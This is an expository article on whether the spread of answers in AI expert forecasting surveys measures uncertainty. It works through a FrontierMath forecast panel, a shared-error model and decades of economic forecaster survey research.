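# Does disagreement in AI expert surveys measure real uncertainty about AI progress?

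## What the spread of answers can and cannot show

In expert surveys about artificial intelligence (AI), people who build, study or regulate the technology give numerical forecasts of its future. Some forecasts look a few months ahead, such as the best score any AI system will reach on a mathematics test by December. Others give the year in which machines will be able to do most human work. The answers usually differ widely, and readers often take the size of the spread as a measure of how uncertain the future is.

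Economists have long treated disagreement among forecasters as a sign of uncertainty. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) reviews the main surveys of economic forecasters in the United States and the euro area, and notes that researchers still commonly use disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty when they have no direct measure of it. Disagreement is convenient because researchers can measure it on the day of the survey, whereas they can measure forecast errors only later. Whether it is a good proxy depends on how the differences between forecasts relate to the forecasters' shared error, and a survey alone cannot show that.

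### One question, three quantities

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts from industry, universities and policy organisations to forecast the highest score any AI model would reach on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. FrontierMath is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems, and its problems typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best recorded score when the survey opened was 19 percent, and the experts were forecasting roughly half a year ahead. Each expert gave a median, which they thought the outcome was as likely to exceed as to fall below, and a 25th and a 75th percentile, between which they thought the outcome had an even chance of falling.

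Disagreement, or spread, is the distance between forecasters' central answers to the same question. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 27.3 to 37.5 percent, an interquartile range of 10.2 percentage points.

Individual uncertainty is the width of the range one forecaster gives. The panel's median 25th percentile was 23.3 percent and its median 75th percentile was 41.3 percent, which puts the typical expert's range at about 18 points. Murphy and colleagues caution that this pair of medians is not an ordinary confidence interval, because the two numbers need not come from the same person, but it does indicate how unsure the experts were.

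Consensus error is the distance between a panel's consensus, which may be its mean or its median, and what happened. Here the consensus is the median of the experts' medians, 31 percent. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI's review of a different survey with the same benchmark and closing date, gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 40.7 percent, so the consensus was 9.7 points too low. That score is for an earlier version of the benchmark. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI, which develops the benchmark, released an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

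The outcome, 40.7 percent, fell outside the middle half of the answers but just inside the range that a typical expert gave. A reader who treated the spread of answers as the measure of uncertainty would therefore have been more surprised by the outcome than one who looked at the experts' own ranges.

Consulting other people did not help either. Murphy and colleagues put the same question to superforecasters, generalists with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and their predictions resembled the experts'. The median answer from the public was 27 percent. All of these groups erred in the same direction, and the spread of answers does not measure the part of the error they shared.

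### The error that forecasters share

A small model makes the point exact. Write y for the outcome and fᵢ for the answer of forecaster i. The forecaster's error has two parts:

fᵢ − y = L + eᵢ

L is the common error, shared by all members of the panel. It comes from sources they all rely on, such as an out-of-date figure or a trend line, and from events none of them foresaw. The individual error eᵢ varies by forecaster. Under the model's assumptions, the individual errors have an average of zero and are independent of one another and of L.

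Now compare two members of the panel. Their answers differ by

fᵢ − fⱼ = eᵢ − eⱼ

and L has dropped out. The same happens when one measures each answer from the panel's mean. The variance of the answers (the average squared distance from their mean) therefore estimates Var(e), the variance of the individual errors, however large L may be. A panel whose members are all wrong by 30 points in the same direction looks, on the day of the survey, exactly like a panel that is right on average.

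A single forecaster suffers from both parts of the error. Because they are independent, their variances add, and a typical forecaster's error variance is

Var(L) + Var(e)

For the consensus, take the mean of all N answers. Its error is L plus the average of the N individual errors. Averaging leaves L untouched, since the average of N copies of one number is that number. The individual errors partly cancel, and the variance of their average is only Var(e)/N. The error variance of the mean forecast is therefore

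Var(L) + Var(e)/N

With many forecasters the second term all but vanishes. What remains is Var(L), about which the spread carries no information of its own.

Suppose 100 forecasters answer and their individual errors have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 points. If their common error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the variance of the consensus error is 4 + 100/100 = 5, so the consensus typically misses by about 2.2 points. If the common error has a standard deviation of 20 points, the variance is 400 + 1 = 401 and the typical miss is about 20 points. The spread of answers is 10 points in both cases. The table adds two more panels. All its figures are in points, and "typical" means the square root of the average squared miss.

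| Common error | Individual error, seen as spread | Typical miss of one forecaster | Typical miss of the mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10.2 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 22.4 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 2 | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20.1 | 2.8 |

Surveying more people does not remove an error they all share. Increasing the panel from 100 to 1,000 members reduces the typical error from 2.2 to 2.0 points when the shared error is small, but the typical error stays close to 20 points when the shared error is large.

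The panel's median on the FrontierMath question was off by 9.7 points, and nearly all of that must have been error that the experts had in common. The interquartile range of their answers was 10.2 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.6 if the answers were bell-shaped. With that spread, chance differences between experts would typically have moved the median by about 1 point, even if only 100 had answered. One possible source of the common error is the 19 percent baseline that the survey gave every respondent, because another model reached 29 percent in August 2025, soon after the experts had answered. But a single question supplies only one draw of L, so it can show that the common error was large this time but not how large such errors usually are.

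Economists worked out this arithmetic before anyone applied it to AI. In *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, Lahiri and Sheng (2010) split forecast errors into common and individual shocks. They showed that the uncertainty of a forecast equals the disagreement among forecasters plus the variability they expect in future common shocks. By their account, disagreement is a good proxy for uncertainty only to the extent that the second term stays small or steady, which depends on the stability of the forecasting environment and the length of the horizon. Their sum corresponds to the typical forecaster's variance, Var(L) + Var(e). The spread is an even poorer guide to the error of the consensus, because averaging removes most of the individual error that disagreement measures.

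Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, had reached the same structure for analysts who forecast company earnings. They write V for the average analyst's error variance, C for the part that analysts share and D for the expected variance of their forecasts, so that V = C + D. The fraction of the uncertainty that is common is ρ = C/V, and therefore

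D = V(1 − ρ)

Disagreement therefore grows when forecasters know less, because V rises, and shrinks when they rely more on the same information, because ρ rises. The squared error of the mean forecast, C + D/N, grows with both V and ρ, so an increase in ρ alone reduces disagreement but makes the average less accurate. In the worked example, ρ is about 0.04 when the common error is 2 points and 0.8 when it is 20, but the disagreement, V(1 − ρ), is 100 in both cases.

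Barron and colleagues also derive the errors from what the forecasters know. In their model, every analyst starts from the same public estimate and receives a noisy private signal that nobody else sees. Each analyst reports the best weighted average of the two, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. For example, if the public estimate has a typical error of 20 points and the private signals have a typical error of 60, the best forecast gives the signal a weight of one tenth. The answers then scatter by a tenth of 60, or 6 points, but the mean of a large panel typically misses by 18 points, because every analyst gives the public estimate a weight of nine tenths and averaging doesn't remove an error they all share.

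If the hints are good, with a typical error of 6.7 points, the best forecast gives them a weight of nine tenths. The answers then scatter by nine tenths of 6.7, or 6 points again, but the mean of a large panel now misses by 2 points. Forecasters who know next to nothing beyond the public estimate therefore disagree as much as forecasters who almost know the answer. Disagreement is greatest, at 10 points, when the hint and the public estimate are equally precise.

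Barron and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out reasons analysts may have to publish optimistic numbers. It also leaves out the possibility that analysts copy one another, which blurs the line between public and private information. The model further assumes that anything two analysts share is shared by all of them. A survey of AI researchers could easily violate this assumption. If optimists share one error and pessimists another, the difference between the groups adds to the spread, and surveying more people will not average out the groups' errors.

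Some of the spread may come from how forecasters summarize their beliefs rather than from error. Clements and colleagues point out that a forecaster who gives a single number may be reporting the mean, the median or the most likely value of the outcomes they consider possible. These differ when the distribution is lopsided, so two people with identical beliefs can appear to disagree. Murphy and colleagues avoid this by asking for percentiles.

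### When the spread would be informative

The spread of answers could still serve as a gauge if Var(L) and Var(e) rose and fell together from one question to the next. If Var(L) were always k times Var(e), the typical consensus miss for a large panel would be the square root of k times the standard deviation of the answers, and anyone who knew k could calculate the typical miss from the spread. At k = 4, a standard deviation of 10 points would mean a typical miss of 20 points.

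This condition is plausible, because a hard question leaves more room both for private guesswork and for everyone to overlook the same thing. But it need not hold mathematically. *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (2023) derives, in a model of economic forecasts, an error variance that rises separately with shocks common to all forecasters and with noise in each forecaster's own information.

Disagreement and uncertainty can even move in opposite directions. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes what happens when the information that forecasters share grows old. Without fresh news, they all fall back towards the same long-run average, so their answers converge while each of them becomes less able to predict the outcome. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) describes a milder case, in which forecasters disagree more when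 inflation is below target, although each stays as confident as before. We would need to check resolved questions to learn whether disagreement and uncertainty move together in AI forecasts.

### Why disagreement can improve the consensus

The usual reading treats disagreement as a bad sign for the consensus. An exact identity points the other way. For any set of forecasts and any outcome,

squared error of the mean = average squared individual error − variance of the forecasts

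If three forecasts are 40, 60 and 80 and the outcome is 90, the mean forecast of 60 misses by 30, so its squared error is 900. The individual forecasts miss by 50, 30 and 10, and the squares of those misses (2500, 900 and 100) average 1166.7. The forecasts lie 20, 0 and 20 from their mean, and the squares of those distances average 266.7. Subtracting the second average from the first gives 1166.7 − 266.7 = 900, which equals the squared error of the mean.

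*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the short proof line by line. Each individual error equals the error of the mean plus the forecaster's distance from the mean. When these errors are squared and averaged, the cross term disappears because the average distance from the mean is zero by definition, and only the two squared terms remain. The proof doesn't require forecasters to be independent or honest, or their errors to be normally distributed. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits the result to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1995 for machine learning, where engineers average the outputs of several models. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the idea to many other ways of scoring errors, where diversity again has the opposite sign to the other components of the error.

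Because the formula subtracts the variance, more disagreement means a more accurate consensus when individual accuracy is held fixed. If three forecasters all say 55.8 and the outcome is 90, their average squared error is about 1167, the same as before, but their mean misses by 34.2 instead of 30. The last two rows of the table above show the same effect on a larger scale. A typical forecaster misses by 20.1 points in both panels. The mean of the panel that agrees closely is no better than its members, while the mean of the widely scattered panel misses by 2.8 because individual errors cancel.

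The condition about individual accuracy matters because spreading forecasts apart can also make them less accurate on average. Forecasts of 58, 60 and 62 have a mean of 60, which also misses 90 by 30 points. Their variance is 2.7 and their average squared error is 902.7. Moving them apart to 40, 60 and 80 raises both figures by the same amount, so the consensus is no more accurate. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) notes that greater diversity among combined models may also increase their average error.

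The exact subtraction also holds only for squared errors and the mean, whereas AI surveys mostly report medians and readers mostly think in terms of plain distance from the outcome. By that measure, the three forecasters miss by 50, 30 and 10, an average of 30, and their mean forecast also misses by 30. Averaging does not reduce the error because all three forecasts were too low. It helps only if some forecasts fall on each side of the outcome, and a large shared error puts them all on the same side.

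The identity and the common reading therefore apply to different comparisons. More spread goes with a smaller consensus error when individual accuracy is fixed, but it may go with a larger one when questions vary in difficulty, because individual accuracy is worse on harder questions. In the notation of Barron and colleagues, an observer who sees only the spread (D) cannot tell whether it is high because individual uncertainty (V) is high or because the correlation between forecasters' errors (ρ) is low, and these have opposite effects on the accuracy of the average.

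### Three tests against the record

Once outcomes are known, researchers can check in several ways how well the spread of answers measured uncertainty. These checks are easy to confuse, and a panel may do well on one and badly on another.

A panel passes the *coverage test* if the outcome falls inside its range. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. The result depends on which range is used. The distance from the lowest answer to the highest can widen but not narrow as more people respond, so a large panel may pass merely because of its size. The interquartile range does not have this problem, but although it contains half the answers, it will not necessarily contain the outcome half the time.

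Under the common-error model, the middle half of the answers contains the outcome half the time only if common and individual errors happen to be about equally large. With many forecasters and bell-shaped errors, the middle half extends about 0.67 standard deviations of the individual error to either side of the consensus, and the outcome lies inside only if the common error is smaller than that. For the panels of 100 with a spread of 10 points, this happens almost always when the common error has a standard deviation of 2 points, and about 26 percent of the time when it has one of 20. Murphy and colleagues accordingly warn that the percentiles of their experts' medians are not confidence intervals.

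Unlike the spread of answers across a panel, a forecaster's own range should allow for everything the forecaster does not know, including whatever the whole panel has overlooked. Over many questions, ranges given a 50 percent chance of containing the outcome should therefore contain it about half the time. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration.

Some surveys publish a third kind of range, from the pooled distribution, which is the average of all the forecasters' probability distributions. Its variance is the average individual variance, which reflects each forecaster's own uncertainty, plus the variance of the forecasters' means, which reflects their disagreement. In the panel of Murphy and colleagues, the two parts are about equal. The pooled range can be too wide. If every forecaster is well calibrated and states a variance of Var(L) + Var(e),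 pooling adds Var(e) a second time. For a common error of 2 points and an individual error of 10, the pooled distribution has a standard deviation of 14.3 points, while the consensus typically misses by 2.2. A pooled range may therefore contain the outcome very often and still be a poor measure of how wrong the consensus is likely to be.

The *ranking test* sorts resolved questions by spread and checks whether the consensus error rises with it. This test comes closest to what survey readers assume, but it needs a surprising number of questions. Suppose spread perfectly predicted the typical size of the common error, so that doubling one doubled the other. The error on any question would still be a single draw, and a draw from a wide distribution may land near zero. If errors were bell-shaped, a question with twice the spread of another would have the larger error only about 70 percent of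 the time. Five or six questions are therefore too few to establish such a relation or rule it out.

The *size test* is whether the spread is about as large as the miss. A panel can pass the ranking test and fail this one, for example if every miss is five times the spread. The spread would still put the questions in the right order, but anyone who read it as a margin of error would be badly wrong each time. *Experts' earning forecasts* reports such a gap for company earnings, where analysts' forecasts lie on average 3 to 10 times closer to one another than to the actual result.

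### Correlations that prove less than they seem to

The ranking test most often makes disagreement look like a good measure of uncertainty for the wrong reason. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) is a clear example, using language models instead of human experts. Ramdowar works for the company behind the forecasting platform and used its archive of forecasts by ten configurations of Google's Gemini models, grouped into seven frameworks. They had forecast the prices of 232 assets, mostly shares, about three months ahead, on four occasions each. The average forecast missed by 10.31 percentage points in the quarter of cases with the least disagreement and by 21.05 in the quarter with the most.

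Past volatility may explain that apparently strong success for disagreement as a gauge. Ramdowar also scored a rule that ignores the forecasters and always predicts no change in price. Its errors rose from 9.89 to 21.15 points across the same groups. Disagreement was high for assets whose prices had already been volatile, and such assets are hard to predict by any method. Among assets with similar past volatility, Ramdowar found no clear tendency for errors to be larger when disagreement was greater.

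One weakness of the comparison is that most of the forecasts were close to zero, with a median size of about 3 points, so their errors could hardly have differed much from those of a no-change rule. The disagreement would also have been useful to someone who only wanted to know which forecasts would miss by a lot. But the price history provided much the same information, and a test of spread needs a simple baseline like that to show whether the forecasters' differences add anything.

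Differences in horizon also produce a correlation between spread and error, because forecasters disagree more and miss by more when they look further ahead. Clements and colleagues describe how the American survey collects eight successive forecasts of one year's inflation, the earliest nearly two years before the year ends and the last with less than a quarter to go. If all eight are pooled over many years, spread will probably appear to predict error, even if it predicts nothing among forecasts made at the same distance. On the FrontierMath question, the interquartile range of the experts' medians also grew with horizon, from 10.2 points for the end of 2025 to 28.7 for 2027 and 30 for 2030. Later dates are obviously harder to forecast, so the fair comparison is between questions with similar horizons.

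Bounded scales also make larger spreads go with larger misses. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100 percent, so a forecast of 95 can be too low by at most 5 points. The spread is limited too, since answers with a mean of 50 can have a standard deviation of up to 50 points, but answers with a mean of 95 can have one of only about 22. Questions whose forecasts and outcomes both lie near an end of the scale will have small spreads and small misses, while questions in the middle have room for large ones. The resulting correlation comes partly from the scale and may owe nothing to the forecasters' knowledge. Amounts of money or computing power have no ceiling, and a question about billions of dollars will have larger spreads and misses, in dollars, than one about millions. For such amounts, it is better to compare ratios or logarithms.

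The last difficulty is that questions answered in the same year are not independent trials, because their answers depend on the same course of events. If AI develops faster than the panel expected, many benchmark scores will exceed the forecasts, and those misses will all reflect the same error. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and on a test of computer use are quite correlated with scores on three benchmarks of programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, perhaps because they all reflect a single underlying capability.

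Correlated errors can greatly reduce the information that many questions provide. If the errors on M questions have a correlation of r, their average is only as reliable as the average of M/(1 + (M − 1)r) independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions are as informative as about 1.9 independent ones, and a hundred are as informative as just under 2. Ramdowar's 928 outcomes likewise come from four overlapping periods, and Ramdowar accepts that they cannot establish how the results would look in a different market. More questions about the same December add little to a test of the common error, while outcomes from other years add much more.

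## Economic and weather forecasts: what long records show

Surveys of economic forecasters can be checked against outcomes from many different years, so they test disagreement far better than any single batch of questions can. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters began in the last quarter of 1968, and the European Central Bank (ECB) has run a similar survey for the euro area since January 1999. On average, about 40 forecasters answer the American survey each quarter, and a little under 60 answer the European one.

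### How the surveys record disagreement and uncertainty together

Each forecaster gives a point forecast, such as inflation of 2.4 percent, and then assigns a probability to each of the questionnaire's intervals. Researchers can directly compare disagreement, measured by the spread of the point forecasts, with individual uncertainty, measured by the width of each forecaster's probability distribution.

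Calculating a standard deviation from a forecaster's histogram requires a guess about how the probability is distributed within each interval. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to inflation between 1 and 2 percent, 60 percent to between 2 and 3, and 20 percent to between 3 and 4. If all the probability sits at the midpoints, the standard deviation is 0.63 percentage points. Spreading it evenly within each interval adds a twelfth of the squared interval width to the variance, which raises the standard deviation to 0.70 points.

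That difference is harmless when intervals are narrow but serious when they are wider. Clements and colleagues record that the American survey's organisers widened its inflation intervals from one point to two in 1981, went back to one in 1992 and cut them to half a point in 2014. A forecaster who puts everything in one two-point interval has a standard deviation of zero by the first method and 0.58 by the second. In a 1994 study at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, McNees found ten forecasters who had done this for 1986. A researcher who compares uncertainty across decades can easily mistake the effect of new intervals for a change in forecasters' confidence.

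The intervals at either end also cause problems because they have no outer limit. In early 2009 the lowest interval for euro-area growth was "-1 percent or less", and many forecasters put most of their probability there. Their histograms looked narrow, so they appeared unusually certain at the depth of the financial crisis. Stated uncertainty is therefore an imperfect measure, apart from the question of whether disagreement can stand in for it.

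Most studies of these records compare forecasters' disagreement with their stated uncertainty. This can show whether forecasters feel less sure when they disagree more, but not whether their uncertainty matches their later errors. Fewer studies compare disagreement with the errors themselves. Readers of surveys care about those errors, but each period has only one outcome, so a convincing answer takes decades.

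### Do forecasters who disagree also feel unsure?

In 1987, Victor Zarnowitz, who founded the American survey, and Louis Lambros made the first comparison between forecasters' disagreement and their stated uncertainty, using answers from 1968 to 1981. They found a modest positive association. They also showed that the two need not go together, because forecasters can all give the same number while considering it little better than a guess, or hold opposite views with complete confidence.

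In *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty* (2003), Giordani and Söderlind made the strongest case for disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Using inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2001, they concluded that disagreement was a better proxy than earlier work had indicated. Disagreement accounted for roughly half of the variation in average individual uncertainty, a correlation of about 0.7.

Part of that result may come from how Giordani and Söderlind measured uncertainty. They fitted a bell curve to each histogram, including histograms that used only two intervals. *The Measurement and Characteristics of Professional Forecasters' Uncertainty* (Boero, Smith and Wallis, 2014) shows that this method fails for two-interval histograms. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance to inflation between 1.5 and 2 percent and a 70 percent chance to inflation between 2 and 2.5 percent. The fit keeps improving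 as the curve gets narrower, so the best-fitting curve has zero width. The software returned a positive width only because it stopped searching before the width reached zero.

High inflation may also explain much of the association. In an earlier version of the study, covering 1969 to 1999, Giordani and Söderlind reported that uncertainty was highly correlated with inflation and that disagreement also rose with it. High inflation in the 1970s would then have raised both measures together, much as past volatility did for the share prices in Ramdowar's study. Disagreement could still have been a useful proxy for uncertainty in that decade, because a proxy doesn't have to be a cause. But this explanation gives little reason to expect the same association once inflation has settled down.

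Lahiri and Sheng define total uncertainty as disagreement plus the variability of common shocks. They expected disagreement to work best as a proxy for uncertainty in stable periods and at short horizons. In their model, forecasters start with different prior beliefs and then receive the same public news. If the news is easy to interpret, everyone gives it a lot of weight and disagreement falls. If it is hard to interpret, they rely on their priors, and disagreement mainly reflects how much those priors differ. They found some support for this in the American data, where disagreement and uncertainty moved together meaningfully only when volatility was low.

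Later work on the American survey was less favourable. Rich and Tracy review this literature, including their own 2010 article, in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (2017). In the 2010 article, they matched forecasters' point forecasts with their histograms and found only a very weak relationship between disagreement and uncertainty. Their sample ran from 1968 to the early 2000s, so it included two calm decades that Zarnowitz and Lambros could not have observed.

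Results from the Bank of England's survey are the opposite of Lahiri and Sheng's. The survey covers financial firms, academic institutions and consultancies, mostly in London, and each question typically gets slightly more than 20 usable answers. Boero, Smith and Wallis first studied the years 1996 to 2005 and found no useful relationship between disagreement and uncertainty. Inflation had been so steady that neither measure moved much. They then examined the 27 surveys from May 2006 to November 2012, which span the financial crisis, and found strong correlations between disagreement and uncertainty at every forecast horizon.

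| Correlation of disagreement with stated uncertainty | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Economic growth | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Boero and colleagues concluded that disagreement is a useful proxy for uncertainty only when it fluctuates widely. They noticed the same pattern in the American studies, which had found it useful in the turbulent years up to 1981 but not over the longer sample.

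One team expects disagreement to be a good proxy for uncertainty in calm periods, and another finds that it works in a crisis. Separating the level of uncertainty from its changes resolves some of this conflict. Suppose that in quiet years the variance of the forecasts stays near 1 while the variance of the common shocks drifts between 0 and 0.4. Disagreement then never understates total uncertainty by more than about 30 percent, so it is a fair guide to the level, but it does not track the changes. If a crisis raises the variance of the forecasts to 5, total uncertainty must rise too, because disagreement is part of it. The correlation between disagreement and total uncertainty will then be high whatever the common shocks do.

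The British correlations also rest on less evidence than 27 surveys and six series might suggest because, as Clements and colleagues point out, observations from the onset of the crisis, a single event, largely drive them. Disagreement and stated uncertainty rose together, but stated uncertainty rose proportionately less in all six series, so the growth in disagreement overstates how much less sure the forecasters became.

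The euro area went through the same crisis, but Abel, Rich, Song and Tracy (2016) found only a very weak relationship between uncertainty and disagreement in the ECB's survey. In *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, an unfinished draft on the same survey, Binder, McElroy and Sheng observe that both measures rose in the recession but only uncertainty stayed high afterwards, which is one likely reason the relationship was so weak.

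Binder and colleagues also compared forecasts for one, two and five years ahead. Average uncertainty nearly always grew with the horizon, and the one-year and two-year figures explained between 85 and 91 percent of the variation in the five-year figure. One-year and two-year disagreement explained 54 percent of the variation in five-year disagreement for unemployment, 36 percent for inflation and only 5 percent for growth.

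Forecasters may disagree less about the distant future than about the near future. In the third quarter of 2009, the variance of their growth forecasts was 0.61 for one year ahead and 0.07 for five years ahead. Most expected growth to return to around 1.8 percent eventually, and they disagreed about how it would get there. If disagreement measured uncertainty, growth would have been much easier to predict five years ahead than one year ahead. But over the whole period, about three quarters of the forecasters gave a wider range for growth at five years than at one.

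*A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (Rich and Tracy 2018; journal version 2021) examines individual forecasters in the euro-area survey from 1999 to 2017. Rich and Tracy compared the average distance between each person's point forecast and everyone else's with the width of that person's own histogram. That distance explained 0.6 percent of the variation in uncertainty about growth, 0.5 percent for inflation and 0.1 percent for unemployment.

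A second version of the measure compared entire histograms instead of point forecasts and explained between 5 and 10 percent of the variation. Some of that improvement is automatic, because a forecaster with an unusually wide histogram will differ from the others for that reason alone. Rich and Tracy also analyzed the years before 2008 and after 2009 separately. Lahiri and Sheng's model implies a stronger relationship in the calmer years, but the differences between the two periods were small and statistically insignificant.

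These tiny percentages need careful reading because Rich and Tracy asked whether people who stand apart from the panel are less sure of themselves, while a survey reader wants to know whether the panel as a whole is less sure when its members disagree more. Changes from one survey to the next make up only about a tenth of the variation in individual uncertainty, so even a measure that tracked every common rise and fall exactly would have explained no more than a tenth of it. Still, 0.6 percent is a small fraction of a tenth, and the study of the whole panel by Abel and co-authors had also found disagreement to be a poor guide to uncertainty.

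### Some forecasters are always more confident than others

Individual uncertainty and disagreement behave differently partly because confidence is something like a personal trait. For each round of the Bank of England's survey, Boero and colleagues ranked 17 regular respondents by the width of their histograms. They then measured how similar the rankings were over time, using a coefficient that equals 1 if the order never changes and falls towards 0 if it is random. Random rankings would produce a coefficient above 0.07 only about 1% of the time. The actual values were between 0.40 and 0.47 for both variables and all three horizons.

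Forecasters who were confident about one variable or horizon also tended to be confident about the others. When Boero and colleagues compared each forecaster's average rank across inflation and growth and across the three horizons, the coefficient was 0.88. Confidence was almost unrelated to optimism. Some forecasters persistently expected low inflation and high growth, and others the reverse, but neither group gave systematically narrower ranges. Other researchers have found similarly stable differences in uncertainty among members of the American public surveyed about inflation.

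Rich and Tracy followed euro-area forecasters from one survey to the next. About 75 percent of the most uncertain quarter of forecasters were still in that group three months later. Of the quarter whose point forecasts lay furthest from the others, only 33 percent were still in that group for growth, and about 42 percent for inflation and unemployment. Rich and Tracy then divided the variation in each measure into a part that all forecasters shared in a given survey and a part that reflected lasting differences between them.

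| Share of the variation, in percent | Growth | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement: changes from survey to survey | 44.0 | 28.7 | 36.2 |
| Disagreement: lasting differences between forecasters | 5.7 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Uncertainty: changes from survey to survey | 8.0 | 10.8 | 11.7 |
| Uncertainty: lasting differences between forecasters | 47.7 | 45.8 | 39.2 |

Disagreement mostly follows events, while stated uncertainty mostly depends on who is speaking. It is hardly surprising that they correlate weakly.

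The average of stated ranges, which organisers of AI surveys use, can therefore change simply because different people respond. Suppose a panel has ten forecasters whose standard deviation is always 0.5 points and ten for whom it is always 1 point. The average is 0.75. If four of the more confident forecasters skip a survey, the average rises to 0.81, although nobody has changed their mind. Boero and colleagues found a respondent who had the highest uncertainty in the panel for ten surveys running, missed the next one, and returned with ordinary answers and a different habit of rounding. They suspected that the institution had changed its staff, model or methods. They recommend comparing successive surveys using only the people who answered both.

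A narrow range also does not identify a better forecaster. McNees found essentially no correlation between American forecasters' confidence and the accuracy of their point forecasts, after adjusting for some of them having answered in easier years.

### Does disagreement predict the size of the miss?

McNees examined whether the consensus is more accurate when forecasters agree closely. Early in 1994, three well-known American surveys showed the same consensus for the coming year, and the forecasts were extraordinarily close together. McNees checked the record of one of these surveys, the Blue Chip, for 1978 to 1992. The range of each October's forecasts for economic output had a correlation of −0.19 with the eventual error of the consensus. Among the other five variables, the highest correlation was 0.19, for output before adjustment for inflation, and it fell to −0.31 without the forecast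 for 1982.

The Blue Chip panel's membership changed over the years, which could have obscured a real relationship, so McNees repeated the exercise with 12 forecasters who had answered every year. For output, the correlation rose to 0.31, or 0.17 without 1982. But this time he compared disagreement with the forecasters' average individual error. That average partly reflects how much the forecasters differ from one another, so we would expect some positive correlation even if disagreement were unrelated to the error of the consensus.

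Fifteen years are also too few to settle the matter, because even a perfect gauge would produce a modest correlation. Suppose that the spread in each year exactly equals the standard deviation of the consensus error, and that the errors are bell-shaped. Write c for the standard deviation of the spread over the years, as a fraction of its average. The correlation between the spread and the absolute size of the error is then

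0.80c / √(c² + 0.36)

If the spread typically varies by 30 percent around its average (c = 0.3), the correlation is only 0.36. At c = 0.5 it is 0.51, and it can never exceed 0.80, because forecasts may miss by only a little even in a year of wide uncertainty. With 15 observations and a measured correlation of −0.19, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.36. The Blue Chip record therefore doesn't support using disagreement as a gauge of uncertainty, but it barely rules out a perfect gauge whose spread varies moderately.

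Other evidence suggests that the shared part of the error dominates. Rich and Tracy found that most of the variation in accuracy in the euro-area survey came from differences between survey rounds, as some quarters were hard for everybody to forecast. Within a round, forecasters who were far from the others tended to be less accurate, and they also revised their forecasts by more in the following survey. Distance from the panel can therefore help identify which members to trust, but not how far the whole panel is about to miss.

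The last quarter of 2008 is the extreme case. Binder and colleagues report that the average euro-area forecast for growth one year ahead was 1.2 percent, and the economy then shrank by 5.5 percent. Forecasters across the panel shared this miss of 6.7 points. Their stated uncertainty was also low. The average variance of their histograms was 0.3, a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, so the miss was about twelve times the typical forecaster's own standard deviation. Forecasters widened their ranges only once the recession was fully under way, and they kept them wide after the errors had shrunk.

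*Disagreement versus uncertainty* (Krueger and Nolte, 2016) reports the most favorable result for disagreement as a guide to uncertainty. Rather than taking the spread of survey forecasts at face value, it used the whole cross-section to predict the distribution of American economic outcomes in real time. The cross-section can help, provided that the statistical model is simple enough to avoid overfitting. A model with a single parameter, which uses changes in the cross-section over time, did well. Learning how the scatter of forecasts translates into a distribution of outcomes requires past records of both.

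Forecasters' own ranges have a mixed record against outcomes. McNees examined 394 inflation histograms from 33 people who had each answered at least ten times between 1969 and 1993. He counted how often inflation fell inside the range to which each person had given a 90 percent chance. For 29 of the 33, the share of hits was statistically compatible with 90 percent. For ranges given a 50 percent chance, 31 of the 33 passed the equivalent test.

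That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the average forecaster in the sample supplied only 12 histograms. With so few, a forecaster would count as overconfident at the 90 percent level only if inflation had fallen outside the range at least five times, when one or two misses would be normal. McNees also found stronger evidence of overconfidence, which was that about 70 percent of the forecasters had at least once given zero probability to the inflation rate that occurred. Of those 53 surprises, 33 came in 1973 and 1974, when wage and price controls ended, oil prices soared, and the ranges failed for nearly everybody at the same time.

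Ranges that are about right on average may also fail to show which years' forecasts will be more accurate. McNees found that most people's forecasts were no less accurate in years when they gave wider ranges, and Abel and co-authors likewise found little link between uncertainty and later accuracy in the euro area. According to Clements and colleagues, American forecasters have tended to give ranges that were too wide for forecasts up to a year ahead and too narrow for the following year. Several central banks have shown the same tendency in their inflation forecasts.

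### Error bands from past misses

A much simpler way to estimate uncertainty is to assume that future errors will be about as large as those of past forecasts with the same horizon. This method uses neither the forecasters' differences nor their stated confidence. David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip developed it for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. They calculated the typical errors of a group of official and private forecasters over roughly the previous 20 years, and the Federal Reserve publishes ranges of this kind next to its policymakers' projections. If errors follow a bell curve and the future resembles the past, the outcome should fall within one typical error of the forecast about 70 percent of the time.

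Measuring uncertainty from past forecast errors has a great advantage because those errors include the error forecasters share, which the spread of their forecasts leaves out. In 2018, Clements compared the forecasters' histograms in the American survey with a benchmark built only from the past errors of the survey's median forecast, and found that the histograms were generally no more informative.

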